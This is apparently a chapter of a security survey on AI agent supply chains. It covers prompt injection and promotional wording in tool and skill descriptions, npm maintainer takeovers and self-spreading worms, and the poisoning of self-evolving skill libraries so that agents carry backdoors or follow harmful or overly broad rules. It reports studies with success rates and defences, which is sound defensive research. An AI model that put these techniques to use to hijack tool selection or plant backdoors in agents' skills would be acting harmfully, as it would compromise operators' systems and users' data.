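An attacker can try to influence which tool or skill an agent chooses by rewriting its description. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this with an attack called ToolHijacker. They added one malicious tool to a library without access to the library's contents, the search system or the model. In a library of 9,650 ordinary tools, the search returned the malicious one more than 95 percent of the time. Across eight models, the agent then chose it in 70 to 100 percent of trials. They also tried five defences, including models trained to resist planted instructions, and judged all of them insufficient. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current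 ones may behave differently.

ToolHijacker's descriptions contain text designed to override the model's judgment, but ordinary promotional wording can be enough to get a tool chosen more often. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used ten tasks with five suitable tools each, so an average tool should be chosen about 20 percent of the time. Changing only the tool's name and description raised this to 34 percent for Llama 3.1 and nearly 82 percent for DeepSeek. For five of the six models, a fixed piece of promotional text worked better than wording tuned by repeated trials, so exploiting the weakness takes little expertise.

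More recent models have the same bias. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) took 100 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and made copies that differed only in the description. Four models, including GPT-5, chose the reworded copy in 77.6 percent of paired trials on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if the wording made no difference. Because both skills in each pair did the same thing, the experiment does not show how often a worse skill would be chosen over a better one.

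Saha and colleagues also tested whether added text could move a skill up the marketplace's search results. Their altered skills reached the top ten in 80 percent of cases. But each competed against only the 20 leading skills in its category, so an average skill would reach the top ten about half the time. A second test is more informative because it used a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which also rewards popularity. An altered skill with an average number of downloads outranked the baseline in 74 percent of cases.

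### Why nobody can reserve a meaning

A false description can thus make an agent fetch the wrong skill from a library, much as a false name can make a user install the wrong package from a registry. In both cases an outsider writes the text that determines which component is selected, and the user sees no warning. An agent that searches its own library and a public marketplace together has the same weakness that Birsan exploited, except that it selects the skill with the closest description instead of the package with the highest version number.

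The comparison fails when it comes to prevention. An installer looks for an exact match, so a registry can give acme-invoices to one owner and refuse everybody else. If a retrieval system instead returns the $k$ descriptions most similar to a task $q$, a new skill with description $d'$ gets in whenever

$$\text{sim}(q, d') > \text{sim}(q, d_{(k)}),$$

where $d_{(k)}$ is the description that previously held the last place. Countless descriptions meet this condition. A registry could not ban them all without also banning honest competitors, who need to say that their skills clean up invoices too.

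Wrong choices are also harder to notice and reproduce with skills than with packages. A substitute skill can do the job perfectly well, whereas a crude substitute package will probably cause an error when a program tries to use it, although its installation code will already have run. An installer with the same settings and registries makes the same choice each time, but an agent may not. When Yan and colleagues repeated some of their runs, the repeats agreed on whether to use the original skill in 88.9 percent of comparisons.

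### Tying a name to one source

For packages, the most direct defence is to give each name one explicit source. For pip, CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* suggests replacing the public registry with the private one in the settings, instead of adding the private one alongside it. The private registry can then supply approved copies of public packages, provided it has a rule against replacing internal packages with public ones. Microsoft added this kind of protection to its package service, Azure Artifacts, and lets organisations opt out.

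Scoped names include the owner. On npm, only the organisation that owns the scope @acme can publish @acme/invoices. Four of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented fell within a scope owned by the developers of Ember, a web framework, so no outsider could register them. Skills can benefit similarly. When Yan and colleagues put a rival skill with the same name in a plugin, Claude Code listed it with the plugin's name in front, and the model used it in only 2.9 percent of runs. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes Skilldex, a skill registry that works like a package manager and supports scoped installation. But scopes do not help much if the agent guesses the owner. Spira and colleagues found that models named the wrong owner for 92 percent of recent popular GitHub repositories.

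A company that cannot use scopes can reserve its private names on the public registry, as PyTorch did. This works for a known list of names, but it makes the list public and has to be repeated for each new package. A company cannot reserve every name a model might invent, although registries can block some likely ones. PyPI told Churilov that, of the more than 100 Python names he had disclosed, its banned names and naming rules left only 41 open to registration.

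A lock file records the exact version of every dependency that a project uses, and sometimes its hash, so the installer won't switch to a higher version published elsewhere. A skill that runs a package by name alone has no such protection. The agent should therefore resolve and lock each dependency when it admits the skill, after someone has checked the publisher. If the lock file is created after the wrong package has been installed, later installs will use that package too.

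Skill selection needs its own controls because lock files don't cover it. Sneh and colleagues reduced the bias by having a model paraphrase every description before the agent saw it, which removes some of the persuasive wording. They also had some success with a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, but this kind of filter missed most of the ToolHijacker descriptions. A stricter option is to let the agent search only an approved set of skills, so that it never considers a stranger's description.

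Within that set, an operator can decide in advance which skill the agent should use. Yan and colleagues tested a guard that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the rival skill and pointed it to the original. The agent switched in 96 percent of cases, and compliance with the original skill's requirements recovered to the level of runs that had opened it first. Blocking at that point works well because in 97 percent of the runs that opened the rival first, the agent had not yet changed any files. The guard requires someone to have named the preferred skill, which is easy for a team's release checklist but much harder for a library that agents add to every night.

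## Maintainer takeover and self-spreading package compromises

Scoped names and lock files help an installer fetch a component from the publisher its user expects. They do not protect a user who accepts a new version after someone else has gained control of that publisher's account. Attackers carry out this kind of maintainer takeover by stealing credentials, deceiving the maintainer, or contributing patiently until the maintainer shares publishing rights.

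### event-stream: a handover to a stranger

The npm package event-stream helps JavaScript programs process data as it arrives. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, had not used it for years, though developers still downloaded it about two million times a week. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed Tarr and offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the publishing rights, as volunteers often do with old projects.

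On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that depended on another package, flatmap-stream. A malicious version of flatmap-stream followed on 5 October. It was meant to steal from users of the bitcoin wallet Copay and did nothing to anyone else, so few people had a reason to examine it. Some developers eventually investigated an unexplained warning message, and one of them raised the alarm on 20 November. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared.

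The attacker earned publishing rights rather than stealing a password, so a stronger login would not have prevented the attack. The person behind the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor also earned publishing rights, through years of apparently useful work.

### Shai-Hulud: theft that repeats itself

Stealing a maintainer's account is faster than patiently earning maintainer access. In September 2025, a phishing email lured a developer to a fake npm website. The developer's account had two-factor authentication (a second login step), but the developer entered the one-time code on the fake site, which let the attackers log in. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they used the account to add malicious code to at least 18 popular packages. The code targeted cryptocurrency, and the community appears to have contained it quickly.

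The Shai-Hulud worm appeared a week later. A worm is malware that spreads without further help from its author. When someone installed an infected package, Shai-Hulud stole credentials from their machine. If those credentials allowed publishing to npm, it released infected versions of the victim's packages, and anyone who installed those could become the next victim.

Let $W(i)$ be the set of components that identity $i$ can change, and $A_t$ the set of identities the attacker controls after $t$ rounds. Then

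$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup \{\, j : \text{a machine with } j\text{'s credentials runs an infected component from } W(i),\ i \in A_t \,\}.$$

The worm keeps spreading as long as each round gives it access to a new publisher account. Its spread therefore depends on how many packages each account can change and how many publishers install packages on machines that also hold their publishing credentials.

GitHub, which owns npm, says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. The security company ReversingLabs traced the first infected release to the same day, so detection took hours, compared with more than six weeks for event-stream. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the worm still reached dozens of maintainer accounts, 195 packages and over 500 package versions. GitHub says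 that action by the company and maintainers prevented "an endless stream of attacks".

### A year of successors

The attacks resumed within ten weeks. A new version hit packages from Zapier, Postman, PostHog and others in November 2025, shortly before npm's deadline of 9 December for revoking its oldest type of publishing token, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. (A token is a stored credential that lets software publish without a person logging in.)

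In April and May 2026, a version of the Shai-Hulud worm called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 npm packages and a few on PyPI (Trent, 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*). In May, people who claimed a link to the group behind it published the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it, so a new attacker no longer had to write a worm and only needed to find a first account to steal.

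Several of the later victims make tools for AI agents. On 17 June 2026 an attacker republished 141 packages of Mastra, a popular framework for building agents, in 45 minutes. Makari reports in *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* that each republished package depended on a malicious package that another account had uploaded the day before. The software commentator Voss adds that nobody had ever revoked the hijacked account's publishing rights. The attacker didn't need a worm because that one account could change the whole collection.

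In October, an infected release of Tensorlake, which supplies isolated environments for agents to work in, reached npm. *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) links it to the ChainDrop worm of August. The release followed changes made under a maintainer's identity. Trent reports that researchers flagged it within minutes and npm removed it. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, so its reach was small compared with the other compromises.

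Maintainer takeovers were still happening in November. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026) describes how attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to release malicious versions of a developer library and a desktop application.

### ChainDrop, 4 August 2026

ChainDrop descended from Shai-Hulud and began with the GitHub account of one maintainer, Jared Wray. Wray's packages include keyv, which stores temporary data and had more than 150 million downloads a week, mostly because other popular tools depend on it. Microsoft concludes from the available evidence that the attacker had stolen his credentials.

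*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), a report by the security company StepSecurity, gives a timeline of the attack. The attacker changed Wray's source code at 09:02 UTC and started a release. The project's automated process then published the infected keyv at 09:35, with valid provenance. The first infected package from an unrelated publisher appeared just over three minutes later. A public warning followed at 10:17, npm began removing infected versions at 10:39, and keyv was back to a safe version around 11:15.

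The infected keyv was therefore the current version for about 100 minutes, long enough for the worm to spread far beyond Wray's account. Of the 444 packages StepSecurity counted that day, only 11 were Wray's. The worm had republished the other 433 with credentials stolen from their publishers. At 18:10, two of these packages still had an infected version as the latest release.

News reports put the total at between 400 and more than 1,300 packages, mainly because some reporters confused packages with versions. The worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages, so one package could have many infected releases. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* uses the large figure in its headline, but its text cites the security company Aikido's count of 1,381 versions of 868 packages. The government agencies were more careful. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's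 *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) refers to "over 1,300 package versions", and *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), from Sweden's incident response team CERT-SE, refers to more than 400 packages.

Penligent's *Keyv npm Supply Chain Attack* compares the counts by other security companies, three of which appear here beside Aikido's:

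| Who counted | Packages | Versions | Time of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido | 868 | 1,381 | 4 August, 11:20 UTC |
| StepSecurity | 444 | 2,212 | 4 August, 18:10 UTC |
| SafeDep | 444 | 2,234 | 4 August |
| Socket | 452 | 2,254 | 5 August |

Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,381 versions is inconsistent with later reports. Cybersecurity News' *Keyv npm Package with 127M Weekly Downloads Compromised in Shai-Hulud Attack* (2026) gives the time of that count. StepSecurity counted almost seven hours later and found more versions but only half as many packages, although a running total should never shrink. IT Pro attributes 444 packages and the same 1,381 versions to Aikido, so Aikido probably corrected its package count. The best estimate is about 450 packages and 2,250 versions.

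Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. The affected packages had about two billion combined downloads a month, but that doesn't show how many machines were infected, because one project may download several of the packages many times and most of the downloads were of clean versions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm run in ten separate environments. The group also found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched the worm's pattern for storing stolen data. These figures are a minimum because they cover only what one company could observe.

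Removing the packages stopped new infections but did not clean machines that had already installed one. The worm could also add files to a victim's projects that restarted it when a developer opened those projects in certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, Marinho (2026) warned victims not to begin by revoking stolen credentials, the usual first step, because this could set off a destructive response. Unit 42 found that the component behind this response was present but never started in the sample it studied. Removing the malware before revoking credentials was still safer, since victims could not tell which version they had.

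### The September 2026 worm and agent memory

On 23 September 2026 the same malware appeared on npm and PyPI in two packages from the developer MemTensor. Both were memory software for AI agents. One was a plug-in for OpenClaw, the assistant agent that SkillClaw was built for, and the other was MemoryOS, a Python library. The attacker stole MemTensor's publishing credentials for both registries from its automated release process, according to *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. How the attacker first gained the right to change that process is unconfirmed.

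The malware stole credentials and could publish itself further, but Aikido found no infected packages beyond these two, so "worm" refers only to its ability to spread. By 28 September, five days after the infected releases appeared, both registries again offered a clean version as the latest.

The reported harm was credential theft, not altered memories, but the malware in the plug-in ran when OpenClaw started and used its memory. Software in that position may be able to read what an agent has stored and change what it retrieves. An attacker could tamper with a skill library by compromising the software that manages it instead of the individual skills.

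### What the registries changed

npm began tightening its rules for publishing tokens on 13 October 2025, according to heise online's *After major attack*. Its plan included mandatory two-factor authentication for publishing from a developer's own machine, and tokens that expire after seven days. On 19 May 2026, during the Mini Shai-Hulud attacks, it cancelled every token of its newer type that could publish without a second login step, as VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports.

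GitHub lists further changes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes how many of them alter a default instead of adding an option. This matters because neglected projects rarely switch options on. Each change suits some of the attacks better than others:

| Change | Would probably have helped against | Would not have helped against |
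|---|---|---|
| Tokens that expire after days | Use of a token long after its theft | A worm that uses a stolen token within minutes |
| A 72-hour freeze on publishing after a change of email address or use of a recovery code, for important accounts | Takeover through account recovery | ChainDrop's first stage, which used a GitHub account |
| Staged publishing, where a person approves each release with a second login step (optional) | ChainDrop's first stage | event-stream, whose new maintainer could approve releases |
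| Installation scripts off by default, from npm version 12 | ChainDrop's usual way of starting | The MemTensor malware, which started when someone used the package |
| A three-day wait before GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes a new version | ChainDrop and Tensorlake | event-stream, which went undetected for weeks |

The freeze may apply to one real case, the malicious versions of the package node-ipc that appeared in May 2026. Some reports suggested that the attacker had bought a maintainer's expired email domain and used it to recover the account, though the security company Snyk calls this a lead rather than proof. Since 2025, PyPI has addressed the same weakness differently, by checking for expired domains and no longer trusting email addresses that use them.

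No published comparison shows how many attacks these changes prevented. GitHub had announced all of them before ChainDrop, but they did not prevent it. Some were optional, and others reached only people who had installed the new version of npm, so ChainDrop is weak evidence of how well they work when everyone uses them.

*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the worm reappeared in four npm releases in early September after a gap of 111 days. That puts the start of the gap at about the time npm cancelled the tokens. The cancellation may have stopped that version for a while, but the evidence is circumstantial, and other attackers hit Mastra and keyv during the same months. Attackers may also have had new tokens to steal, because projects whose automated publishing stopped working had to replace their old ones. Microsoft found that ChainDrop still looked for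 tokens that could skip the second login step.

ChainDrop also gives mixed evidence on short-lived credentials. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from automated systems "the number one thing you can do to disrupt these attacks". Yet Wray's projects already used a temporary credential for each release, and the attacker started a release from the hijacked GitHub account. The later spread relied mostly on stolen publishing tokens, so short-lived credentials might have protected many of the 433 other packages, but not keyv, the most popular one.

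The case for delay is stronger, at least on the arithmetic. A user who waits $d$ days before installing a new version avoids a malicious one if the registry removes it after $T < d$ days. A three-day wait would have been enough for keyv, where $T$ was about 0.07 days, but not for flatmap-stream, where $T$ was 52 days. Dependabot's delay covers only the updates it proposes. Someone who asks npm directly for the latest version doesn't get this protection unless they set a minimum age for releases, as Microsoft recommends.

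If everyone waits before installing a new version, a malicious one may go unnoticed until the waiting period ends. This was less of a problem for ChainDrop because security companies scan new npm releases automatically, and StepSecurity says its system flagged the infected ones within minutes. Detection of the event-stream compromise depended on a user noticing something odd.

### Who maintains a skill that an agent wrote?

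A package maintainer decides what goes into a new version, holds the credentials to publish it and is responsible for it. A self-evolving library can split these jobs, as SkillClaw does among its users, its evolver and its central service. None of the three can be held responsible for a bad skill except through the operator who set up the system.

For security, the most useful definition of a maintainer is any person or account that can make a changed skill retrievable without anyone else's approval. In an agent's private library, the maintainers are the agent's own account and anyone who can log in to it. In a pooled system, they are the account that runs the skill-revision pipeline and anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions or settings.

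Users whose sessions feed the pipeline are contributors by this definition, since the pipeline can reject what their sessions suggest. But this protects a skill only as well as the pipeline's checks do, and SkillClaw checks only for usefulness. The stranger who took over event-stream had to ask Tarr for publishing rights, whereas a user of a pooled system can shape a skill without them.

An attacker who steals a user's account can upload misleading sessions, but these affect only the skills they concern and still have to get past the pipeline. With the pipeline's account, an attacker can rewrite any skill directly and skip the tests.

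Wray's identity could change 11 packages, so ChainDrop had to steal more credentials to reach the rest. A pipeline that writes a whole library $L$ can change all of it from the start, so $W(i) = L$ in the notation used for Shai-Hulud. If the library also sends every skill to every user, as SkillClaw does each morning, an attacker who steals the pipeline's credentials can reach every user through the library's normal updates, without a worm.

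A package worm could also carry out that first theft. Agents often install packages during a task, and the machine they work on may hold the credential needed to write to the skill library. Penligent cites a finding by the security company Wiz that ChainDrop searched for credentials belonging to AI tools, including Claude, Codex and Cursor. No public report shows an attacker using such a credential to change a skill library, but an attacker who wanted to do so could steal the credential in the same way.

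Operators can borrow some of the registries' remedies. They can let an agent propose skills but require a separate account to admit them, much like staged publishing. They can also assign different writers to different teams' skills, so that one stolen account can change only part of the library. The Mastra attack is a reason to revoke rights that people and agents no longer need.

Short-lived credentials would help less if an attacker could influence the pipeline itself, because the pipeline would publish the harmful skill with its own valid credential, as keyv's release process did.

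A three-day waiting period would give up much of the speed of SkillClaw's overnight updates, and it helps only if somebody examines the skill in the meantime. Security companies caught ChainDrop within minutes because they watch npm, which is public and which their customers depend on. They cannot see into a company's private skill library, so a malicious change there could easily last as long as the one in event-stream unless the operator arranges its own monitoring.

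## Poisoned experience: when the agent writes the harmful skill itself

An attacker who cannot steal a pipeline's credentials may still get a harmful skill into its library by influencing the system's experience records. The operator's own evolver, the model that turns these records into skills, then writes the harmful skill and saves it, so the attacker never needs direct access to the library.

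Text from a customer's file or a web page gains trust when the evolver turns it into a line of a SKILL.md file, although nobody decided to trust it. An agent working on a task should treat the original text as information, and developers train many models to ignore commands in it. The next agent reads the line in the skill file as a procedure to follow. As with the infected keyv release, a valid signature would not expose the problem.

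### From record to instruction

Chen and colleagues named their attack on this process PoisonedEvolution. In slightly adapted notation, they describe one round of skill-writing as

$$L_{t+1} = L_t \oplus E(F(R_t), L_t).$$

Here $L_t$ is the library, $R_t$ is the pool of records, $F$ is the filter that decides which records the evolver sees, $E$ is the evolver, and $\oplus$ stands for adding or revising skills. The attacker controls only a few of the records in $R_t$. Everything else runs as the operator intended.

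For the attack to work, three conditions must hold:

- **Inclusion:** the record passes the filter and reaches the evolver.
- **Attribution:** the evolver credits the planted behaviour with helping the task and judges it worth repeating.
- **Realization:** the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

Chen and colleagues regard attribution as the distinctive obstacle to the attacker. A poisoned document in a search system only has to be retrieved, but here a model must identify a lesson in it. The evolver may discard the behaviour as an accident, one user's habit or unsafe advice.

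Meeting all three conditions only gets the skill stored. An agent must then select it for a later task, and following it must do damage. Researchers use "attack success" for different points along this path, so their percentages are often not comparable. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, a study of agents that draw bad general rules from particular cases, write the path out as a product. For a later task $x$, it is roughly

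$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) \approx P(\text{stored}) \cdot P(\text{selected} \mid x) \cdot P(\text{applied} \mid x) \cdot P(\text{wrong for } x),$$

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an attacker gets a skill stored nine times in ten, but agents select it for only one task in twenty. Even if they always follow it and it always does damage, the chance of harm on a given task is 4.5 percent.

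### How often the evolver stored the behaviour

Chen and colleagues tested only whether the evolver would write harmful behavior into a stored skill, and they never ran the finished skills. Their main experiment used a spreadsheet skill in SkillClaw, the system that pools many users' sessions. In each trial the evolver received 30 records, three of them from the attacker, and ran one round. The attacker wanted the skill to leak data, delete source files, fetch packages from a different registry, or switch off security checks. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for all four actions.

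Across six models tested as the evolver, the planted behaviour appeared in the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91 percent. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, writing the behaviour into the skill in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen models did so in every trial. Most of the trials in which GPT-5.4 left the behaviour out involved the change of registry, which it included in only 7 of 25 trials. In a separate test, four models had to create a skill instead of revising an existing one, and they included the behaviour in 490 of 600 trials.

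The number of matching records mattered a great deal:

| Attacker's records | Records in the batch | Trials in which the skill contained the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

These trials used a single evolver model, so the exact rates may not carry over to others, but the jump from 5 to 21 is far too large to be chance. Diluting the attacker's three records in a pool of 100 barely helped. Whether the behaviour recurred mattered more than its share of the pool.

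Treating repetition as evidence therefore helps an attacker who can upload more than one record. Requiring support from several independent contributors, which Chen and colleagues tried in a small pilot, is meant to address this weakness.

Trace2Skill, which merges lessons from separately analysed logs, was harder to poison than SkillClaw. The harmful behaviour reached the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5 percent), again with three attacker records in 30. Much of the difference comes from one of the attacker's four aims, getting the skill to advise switching off security checks. This succeeded in 28 of 150 trials with Trace2Skill and 146 of 150 with SkillClaw. Excluding that aim, the rates are 76 percent for Trace2Skill and 89 percent for SkillClaw.

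Chen and colleagues think the reason is that Trace2Skill analyzed failed tasks to find fixes for them, and disabling a check seldom looks like a fix for a broken spreadsheet. If they are right, Trace2Skill was protected because its analysts were looking for fixes, and that protection would not extend to a harmful step that looked like one.

The SkillClaw trials left out two optional safeguards, a judge that rates the quality of sessions and a test of each new skill before release. The 91 percent figure therefore describes the evolver, not the full system with these checks on. It is uncertain whether the release test would have helped, since it measures usefulness. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill fully solved 20, compared with 18 for an agent with no skill. The poisoned skill did not obviously harm performance, but SkillClaw's test compares a new skill with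 its previous version, which could have given a different result.

*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also counts the storage of a harmful skill separately from its later use. It reports a storage rate of 43.5 percent in its basic test on three other self-evolving agents.

### What a reviewer sees in the finished skill

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, found that the evolver can make harmful skills harder to catch in a review before admission. The researchers gave 65 poisoned records to SkillX, a system that breaks each log into several small skills. A model acting as judge flagged 98.5 percent of the records as malicious, but only 11.4 percent of the skills made from them.

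The two percentages have different denominators, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. The 65 records became 264 skills, about four each, and some of those skills may contain only the harmless parts of a record, so the judge would be right to pass them. It flagged about 30 skills. If each record's harmful step had ended up in exactly one skill, the judge would have caught at most 30 of 65, or 46 percent, which is still less than half the rate for the records.

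The second system they tested, Anything2Skill, compiles documents into skills and gave a similar figure. It produced skills from 27 of the 65 poisoned records. The judge flagged all the original records and 44.4 percent of the resulting skills. Anything2Skill wrote nothing from another 65 records whose wording was openly malicious, so its ordinary extraction step in effect acted as a filter, though it wasn't designed as one.

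Summarising logs into a skill removes details that often reveal an attack. A log shows which file an agent opened, where it sent the contents and what the user had asked for, but a skill may keep the action without the circumstances that made it suspicious. An operator should therefore screen logs before the evolver reads them, and show a reviewer the source logs beside the proposed skill. Screening is practical only if the judge seldom flags harmless logs, because a busy service produces far more logs than skills.

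Reviewers also need to be wary of a skill's name and documentation. The judge flagged 11 of 30 sampled skills when it saw only their contents, but 3 of 30 when it also saw their names and documentation. The samples are small, but a second review without the names and documentation would take little extra work.

### Deleting the records afterwards

Ying and colleagues simulated an operator discovering and deleting the poisoned records, using 25 tasks chosen to invite the planted behaviour. The behaviour appeared in 17 tasks when the agent had the records themselves in its context, and in 10 when it used the skills made from them. After the researchers deleted the records, it still appeared in 8.

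The paper reports this eight out of ten as "80 percent persistence". The small drop may be chance, because deleting a log does not change a skill stored elsewhere, and the model that selects skills can choose differently from one run to the next. The experiment therefore confirms what the architecture already implied, but it is still a practical warning, since many operators would consider the incident closed once they had deleted the bad logs. To clean up properly, they need to know which skills came from which records.

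"Triggered" here means only that the agent selected a skill that an automated check, combining pattern matching with the model judge, classified as harmful. No agent carried out a harmful action. The measure can overcount successful attacks, because an agent may decline to follow a skill classified as harmful, and undercount them, because a harmful skill that the check misses cannot count as a success. The low detection rate and the persistence rate therefore do not necessarily describe the same skills.

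One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote, selected and judged the skills, so the results may also reflect behavior specific to that model. In a supplementary check, the researchers had it write code for four tasks with poisoned skills, and the code for three of them contained a risky call. They did not run the code against any live service. They also tried a monitor that blocks risky actions at run time, but only on a handful of tasks.

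A larger test of selection used a SkillX library of 356 skills, 305 of which came from poisoned records. The agent selected a harmful-looking skill for 18 of 32 tasks that invited one, and for 3 of 15 unrelated, harmless tasks. An agent will often pick a bad skill when six out of seven are suspect, so these results are of little help in estimating how often it would pick the only bad skill among hundreds of good ones, which is the situation most operators would face.

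### Effects on later tasks

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) tracks the planted behaviour through to what agents do. The attacker has even less access than in PoisonedEvolution and can only submit tasks and read the answers, so the system's own agent produces the records. The attacker tries to plant a backdoor, an extra action that later agents would perform only when a task contained a certain feature.

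Luo and colleagues tested Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which repeatedly revises a skill and keeps changes that do well on held-out tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if a later agent completed the task correctly and also performed the planted action, a harmless marker. With a Qwen model, an attacker with no access to the library succeeded on 45.6 percent of the relevant tasks for SkillOpt and 51.1 percent for Trace2Skill, averaged over three benchmarks. An attacker who could write the backdoor straight into the skill succeeded on 51.7 percent.

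The rates look moderate because the agent got only about half of these tasks right, with or without the marker. When it did complete a task, it almost always performed the planted action too. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate, about 70 percent on both systems, mostly because it was better at the tasks.

SkillOpt's result also bears on the question the PoisonedEvolution trials left open, because SkillOpt does test its revisions. Luo and colleagues kept its default settings, except that they limited it to one stage of evolution, and the backdoor got through.

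In the main experiment, half of the 40 records in a batch contained the planted behaviour, which is a large share for one user of a busy service to contribute. When only 5 of the 40 contained it, the attack's success rate on SkillOpt was still 39.4 percent. Five further rounds of evolution on harmless records did not remove the backdoor, and the rate stayed between 42 and 47 percent. Safety-tuned versions of two open models gave no consistent protection. The rate fell from 53.9 to 43.3 percent with the smaller model and rose from 47.8 to 51.7 percent with the larger.

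In the attack that Wang and colleagues studied, the planted lesson suits the cases it came from but is wrong as a general rule. It need not mention any harmful action. One of their agents learned to check the weather forecast before making any travel booking, and then did so for an indoor business meeting, which wasted a step and some money. A comparable rule in medicine led an agent to a wrong diagnosis.

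They report storage and use separately, which few of these studies do. With GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the agent stored the intended rule in 77.4 percent of cases and applied it in 59.1 percent. They also built a self-evolving skill for OpenClaw and ran it with GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell from 98.9 to 28.6 percent in mathematics and from 93.1 to 69.4 percent on medical questions.

The attack succeeded more often when the agent wrote the rule itself. When the GPT-4o agent saw the same cases but did not summarise them, the success rate was 47.1 percent, 12 points lower. But the attack had little effect when ordinary cases dominated the batch, and was strongest when the attacker's cases filled it.

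Scanners are poorly suited to this kind of poisoning. An auditing model that looked for harmful or false content cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15 percent, but reduced this one's only to 40.3 percent. Two defences that focused on the rule's scope did better on the same mathematics problems. Making the agent consider a wider range of cases before adopting a rule reduced the success rate to 37.4 percent, and having several agents debate the rule reduced it to 28.9 percent. An operator could use the same idea by testing each new skill, before admitting it to the library, on tasks unlike those it came from, including some where it should not apply.

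### SkillPoison and the attacks that failed

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) took this approach further and cast doubt on the earlier results. Every record in its attack comes from a task the agent completed correctly. The evolver turns a step that was right in those tasks into an overly broad rule, and later agents get answers wrong by following it.

Zhang and colleagues' headline result comes from Trace2Skill on PAWS, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. The poisoned skill led the agent to give the planted rule's wrong answer on 95.71 percent of the questions it had answered correctly with an unpoisoned skill. Overall accuracy fell from 78.6 to 3.8 percent. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the test must have consisted almost entirely of questions on which the planted rule gives the wrong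 answer. Zhang and colleagues did leave out categories of task unrelated to the rule. The damage would be smaller on an ordinary mixture of work.

That figure, from a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is also the highest of many. In the same setting, the rate was 24.1 percent with Qwen 3.8 Flash and 17.2 percent with GPT-5.5. Across two systems and three benchmarks, the average was 54 percent for the DeepSeek model and 32 percent for GPT-5.5. The attacker had unusual power, choosing all 15 records from which the system made the skill and attaching notes to them. With only five records in total, the rate on PAWS was 23.5 percent.

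Before presenting their own attack, Zhang and colleagues tried the two earlier ones, PoisonedEvolution and SkillJack, on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, which builds skills from a user's conversations. They made nine attempts for each pairing of attack and system, 36 in all. Only 3 produced a skill with the complete planted behaviour, all using SkillJack on Trace2Skill. The systems rejected 24 attempts as unsafe, and in the other 9 only part of the behaviour survived.

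Most of these attempts were not strict replications. Ying and colleagues had tested SkillJack on SkillX and Anything2Skill, not on either of the systems used in these attempts. Chen and colleagues had explicitly excluded systems like AutoSkill from their claims. Those 27 attempts show that the attacks do not transfer easily, but they do not contradict the original papers.

The nine attempts with PoisonedEvolution on Trace2Skill do. Chen and colleagues had reported 61.5 percent for that pairing, and Trace2Skill now rejected all nine. If each attempt had a 61.5 percent chance of success, nine failures in a row would have a probability of

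$$(1 - 0.615)^9 \approx 0.0002.$$

Bad luck is therefore an implausible explanation. So is a stricter definition of success, because the system rejected these nine outright instead of producing half-finished skills that a more lenient count would have accepted.

The type of behavior the attacker tried to plant could explain more. Chen and colleagues' success rate on Trace2Skill ranged from 83 percent for deleting files to 19 percent for switching off security checks. At a 19 percent success rate, nine attempts in a row would fail about 15 percent of the time. The model could matter too, since the evolvers in the SkillClaw trials differed by 30 points.

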